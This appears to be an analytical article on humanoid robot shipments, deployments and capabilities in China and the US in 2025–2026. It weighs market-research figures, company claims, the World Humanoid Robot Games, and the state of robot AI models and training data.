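A university buys a G1 to test its own software on. If the robot falls over, a student can pick it up, and the failure may even provide useful data. A factory manager has no use for such failures and needs the same part moved correctly all day. Unitree's sales are good evidence that its hardware is cheap and sturdy enough for researchers, who had few such machines to choose from a few years ago. But they are almost no evidence that the robots are ready for work, and Unitree acknowledged in the prospectus that industrial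 uses were still mostly in development, training and validation.

The industry as a whole looks similar to Unitree, although CGTN reports that Agibot and UBTech concentrate on commercial and industrial uses. IDC found that more than 85% of deployments were in performance, education, data collection and guided tours. Koetsier reports IDC's figures for a slightly different group of uses, made up of laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres (probably the centres that record training data). This group accounted for 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% a year earlier.

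Counterpoint Research gives the most detailed breakdown for the same half-year. More than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and data production, about 19% to service and guiding, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Based on a total of 22,000, manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots. That is a large number for six months, since the industry shipped only 13,000 to 18,000 robots of every kind in all of 2025.

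Smart Analytics Global's figures seem to contradict this. Industrial and commercial applications took more than 70% of shipments, up from about half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The likely explanation is that firms define "commercial" differently. One firm can count a robot hired to dance at a shopping centre as commercial, while another counts it as entertainment. The 70% is almost certainly not the share of robots doing factory work.

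State-owned companies placed many of the orders for humanoids in China in 2025, which totalled more than 2 billion yuan, according to Morgan Stanley findings cited by Chan. The companies wanted the robots for power plants, data centres and entertainment. Some of these orders may reflect government pressure more than any calculation of cost.

Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's increase in humanoid shipments to robots for parks, shops and other public places, as reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Agibot may have almost 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of 2026. UBTech, best known for factory robots, went from about 1,000 humanoids in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter alone. Infox.ru attributes the increase to a new series of lifelike robots designed to interact with visitors.

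Entertainment is a real market for humanoid robots, as Xiong Youjun, head of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, argued in August. Amusement parks can earn money from robots, but they are buying roughly what the gala's producers bought, an attractive performance. Such sales can grow for years without robots getting any better at factory work.

Research firms have been too optimistic about how soon this will change. In January Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for about 72% of annual installations by 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Manufacturing and logistics made up 18% of installations in the first half of 2026. In August Counterpoint predicted only that service and industrial uses would overtake entertainment, research and data production within five years. Its January forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids in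 total by 2027 now looks easy to reach, because sales have grown faster than the firm expected.

### Robots at work in 2026

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, AiMOGA Robotics, a company backed by the carmaker Chery, covered a wall with live video of its robots on duty in Chinese cities. People's Daily's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026), a report originally from the state-run Global Times, notes that none of the screens showed a robot dancing. Other companies also brought lists of robots already at work.

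| Company | Where the robots work | Task | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiMOGA | 31 cities in seven provinces | Directing traffic, warning riders without helmets and illegally parked drivers | The company, in state media |
| Galbot | Nearly 100 pharmacies in more than ten cities | Sorting medicines | The company, in state media |
| UBTech | A logistics firm's customer sites in South Korea and Australia | Sorting | The company, in state media |
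| Agibot | Longcheer and Joyson production lines | Making consumer electronics and car parts | Counterpoint |
| Galaxea AI | JD.com warehouses | Sorting and shelving | State media |
| Unitree | Its own factories | Assembling joint motors, simple testing | The company |

None of these accounts includes an independent measurement, the robots' speed compared with a person's, their failure rate, or how often someone has to step in. Most do not give the number of robots, so "a robot in 31 cities" could mean 31 robots or several hundred.

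Whether a robot is worth having depends on these missing figures. A pharmacy robot that handled 200 orders a day and got 99% of them right would still fail twice a day, and a chain of 100 such shops would have 200 failures a day. Staff already in a shop could correct two orders a day with little trouble. In an unstaffed shop, each failure would mean a customer without medicine or a call to a remote operator, which could make the same robot useless there.

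UBTech's founder admitted that humanoids in Chinese factories were half as efficient as people, which is still the closest thing to a speed measurement. The figure is believable because the admission was against his interest, but it is a single number for many different jobs. According to Counterpoint Research, UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for Walker S factory robots to 5,000, up from 2,000–3,000, which suggests that its customers are fairly satisfied. At the conference, a UBTech vice-president said that manufacturers including Huawei and Foxconn had begun buying robots for their production lines.

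Repeat orders would be better evidence of the robots' value than first orders. A large manufacturer can afford to buy a few dozen robots just to learn about them, but it will order hundreds more only if the first ones are worth the money. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, said that more customers now calculate their return on investment. Robotera started with parcel sorting, where customers set explicit requirements for speed and accuracy. Those customers must be measuring their robots' performance, so the companies probably have figures that they have chosen not to publish.

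The choice of jobs also shows what the robots can and can't do, because people have arranged each setting so that the robot has few decisions to make. AiMOGA's robots work in coordination with the traffic lights, which already signal who should stop. Pharmacies keep boxed medicines in assigned places, and production lines bring the same parts to the same place. These settings are still less controlled than the gala stage, because customers and drivers do unexpected things.

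Homes are much less orderly. In Beijing, Yang Ning, who makes social media content, tried a cleaning service that sends a human cleaner along with a robot, which uses mechanical arms to fold clothes, arrange shoes and change rubbish bags. Yang told Chan that watching it sort the shoes was "amazing" but found it inefficient and too big for a small home. Yang is only one customer, but the company would save a cleaner's wages if it could send the robot alone, so sending both is fairly strong evidence that the robot can't do the job by itself.

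Chan notes that many factories already own single-task robotic arms and may not need many humanoids. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America considers industry and logistics the most promising markets, but describes humanoids as expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

Wang Xingxing largely agrees. The day after Unitree's shares began trading, he told the conference that the company had so far avoided putting robots to work in large numbers because they were not yet efficient or versatile enough to compete with people, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). His remark deserves more weight than announcements of partnerships because new shareholders would have preferred to hear the opposite.

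### The games and the conference in August

The second World Humanoid Robot Games opened in Beijing on 22 August, six months after the gala, with 2,056 robots in 666 teams from 16 countries. Robots had become much faster by then. Tien Kung Ultra, a Beijing robot, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, Xinhua reported, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Robots also beat the human record for 400 metres, according to China Daily's *One giant leap for humanoid kind* (2026).

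Tien Kung Ultra averaged about 10.7 metres a second, more than two and a half times the top speed Unitree gave for WuBOT. It also recorded a standing high jump of 2.88 metres. Xinhua doesn't explain how the organisers measured the jump, and a robot can clear a higher bar by tucking in its legs. If its body did rise 2.88 metres, its legs launched it at about 7.5 metres a second, close to the speed that the gala's robots needed a launcher to reach.

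The ball games test judgement more than a sprint does, since a sprinting robot only has to run in a straight line as fast as it can. In football, a robot must find a moving ball, predict where it will go and choose what to do while opponents get in its way. Nobody can script a match as the directors scripted WuBOT's duels. According to Xinhua, many events ran without remote control, so the robots made at least some of these decisions themselves.

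Robots also traded shots with the Olympic table tennis champion Ding Ning. Xinhua gives no scores, and a champion can easily keep a rally going for the cameras. Football and table tennis involve one ball, a marked playing area and fixed rules, so a robot could excel at both and still fail to open a drawer that sticks.

At the conference, held from 19 to 23 August, visitors to Galaxea's stand could scan a code, order something and watch a wheeled robot pick, pack and label it. This was a better test of handling than Galbot's gala film, because visitors chose the items and everyone present could see a mistake. But Galaxea chose what was on the shelves, and the accounts of the event don't give the number of orders the robot got wrong.

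UBTech said that its robots ran continuously and no longer hung from the overhead rail that often supports exhibition humanoids in case they fall. Galbot's robots folded clothes, fetched goods and made breakfast. Xiong told Global Times that the whole industry had moved from showing off tricks to real deployment. The exhibits support him in that what companies wanted to show had changed a great deal since February, but they are weaker evidence of what robots do outside exhibitions.

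Xi Yue defended the athletic events on practical grounds, saying that marathons and games push companies to improve their hardware and movement control. Juha Röning, a Finnish professor of embedded systems and vice-president of the association euRobotics, said a half marathon proves that the motors and battery can keep going for a long time, even though it isn't work. This reasoning, like Wang Xingxing's argument about stability, also applies to the gala.

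### The missing "brain" and the shortage of data

Engineers often distinguish a robot's "brain", the software that interprets a task and chooses actions, from its "cerebellum", which controls movement. Wang said in August that robots had not yet reached their "ChatGPT moment", when they can handle many kinds of unfamiliar tasks instead of a few they have trained for. He expected it in two to three years at best and five to ten at the slowest. Xiong thought the industry was already very close to it.

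Wang's caution is more convincing, partly because Unitree's own models are at an early stage. In September 2025 the company released a world model, which predicts what will happen next, for example whether a cup will tip over if the robot pushes it. In January 2026 it released a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. According to Gasgoo, Unitree admitted in its prospectus that it had not yet applied its general models to its robots at scale. It was testing a separate industrial model in its own factories.

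Many developers now combine the two types of model. According to Counterpoint Research, a combined system can both predict how a long task will unfold and generate the movements, and this design lets it generalise from few examples or none. Doing so reliably in ordinary workplaces would remove the main obstacle to useful humanoids, but Counterpoint gives no success rates for unfamiliar tasks. Its associate director, Ethan Qi, described industrial and warehouse use in the third quarter as mostly experimental. MERICS also considers the field not yet mature, though Chinese companies are working hard on it.

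Progress has been slow partly because training data is scarce. Geopolitechs argues that what matters most about the data, whether real or simulated, is how many different situations it covers, because a model can't generalise to a situation it has never seen.

The last step goes too far, because a robot that has opened a thousand kinds of drawer can probably open a new kind. But the argument about coverage is sound. Eric Guo, the founder of AI² Robotics, told Chan that robots need data from many kinds of public and private settings to learn more than single tasks, and that collecting it on a large scale could take years.

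Humanoids already in shops and parks can also collect training data. Counterpoint calls unstaffed pharmacies and other shops "vital data training grounds", and ACE Robotics, a Chinese company, is collecting data on how people work in factories, shops and offices. A robot that loses money as a worker could still be worth keeping if its recordings improve later models. A deployment can therefore continue for years without the robot ever doing the job economically.

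Wang hopes to speed up development by having AI do much of the engineering. In what Unitree calls "self-evolving physical AI", models would search research papers, write control code, test it in simulation and run it on real robots. AI systems and human engineers would then judge the results and start again. Parts of this plan are realistic, since AI models already write much ordinary software. It should work best for tasks such as backflips, which can be simulated accurately and scored easily. Folding a shirt is harder to simulate, and robots can't practise in thousands of real homes as quickly as they can in simulation, so the shortage of varied data would remain.

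### American makers on the same measures

American companies ship far fewer humanoids. Omdia put the 2025 shipments of Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla at between 150 and 500 each, according to CGTN. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives about 150 each for Figure and Agility. Agibot shipped more than ten times as many as any of the three.

Tesla's number is particularly uncertain. Counterpoint ranked the company among the world's top five in 2025 with nearly 5% of installations, which would be almost 800 robots, although Tesla had not yet put its Optimus humanoid on public sale. Counterpoint may have included robots that Tesla uses in its own factories. The gap between Chinese makers and those elsewhere hardly narrowed in 2026. Chinese makers had a 95% share in the first half of the year, while companies from all other countries combined accounted for about 1,250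 humanoids.

Chinese robots are also at least 20% cheaper than foreign models on average, partly because they use local parts, Morgan Stanley estimated. Low prices matter most to universities and rental companies, which currently buy the most humanoids. This helps explain why Chinese makers are so far ahead in those markets.

Chan reports that American and Japanese startups, like Chinese ones, are struggling to find buyers in factories and other workplaces. By some measures the United States leads in the AI for robots' "brains", and Chinese makers still depend on Nvidia's technology. But neither Chan nor the research firms compare how fast the robots work or how often they fail, so their findings don't show whether this lead makes American robots better at useful work.

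American demonstrations have raised the same doubts as Chinese ones. Geopolitechs describes a widely shared incident in which an Optimus robot suddenly lifted its hand as if taking off a headset that it wasn't wearing. Viewers suspected, plausibly but without proof, that a remote operator had removed a real headset before disconnecting.

The fairest comparison would be to give a Chinese and an American humanoid the same warehouse job for a month and count the parcels handled, the errors and the times a person had to step in. The American ban on new foreign models will make such a trial harder to arrange in the United States.
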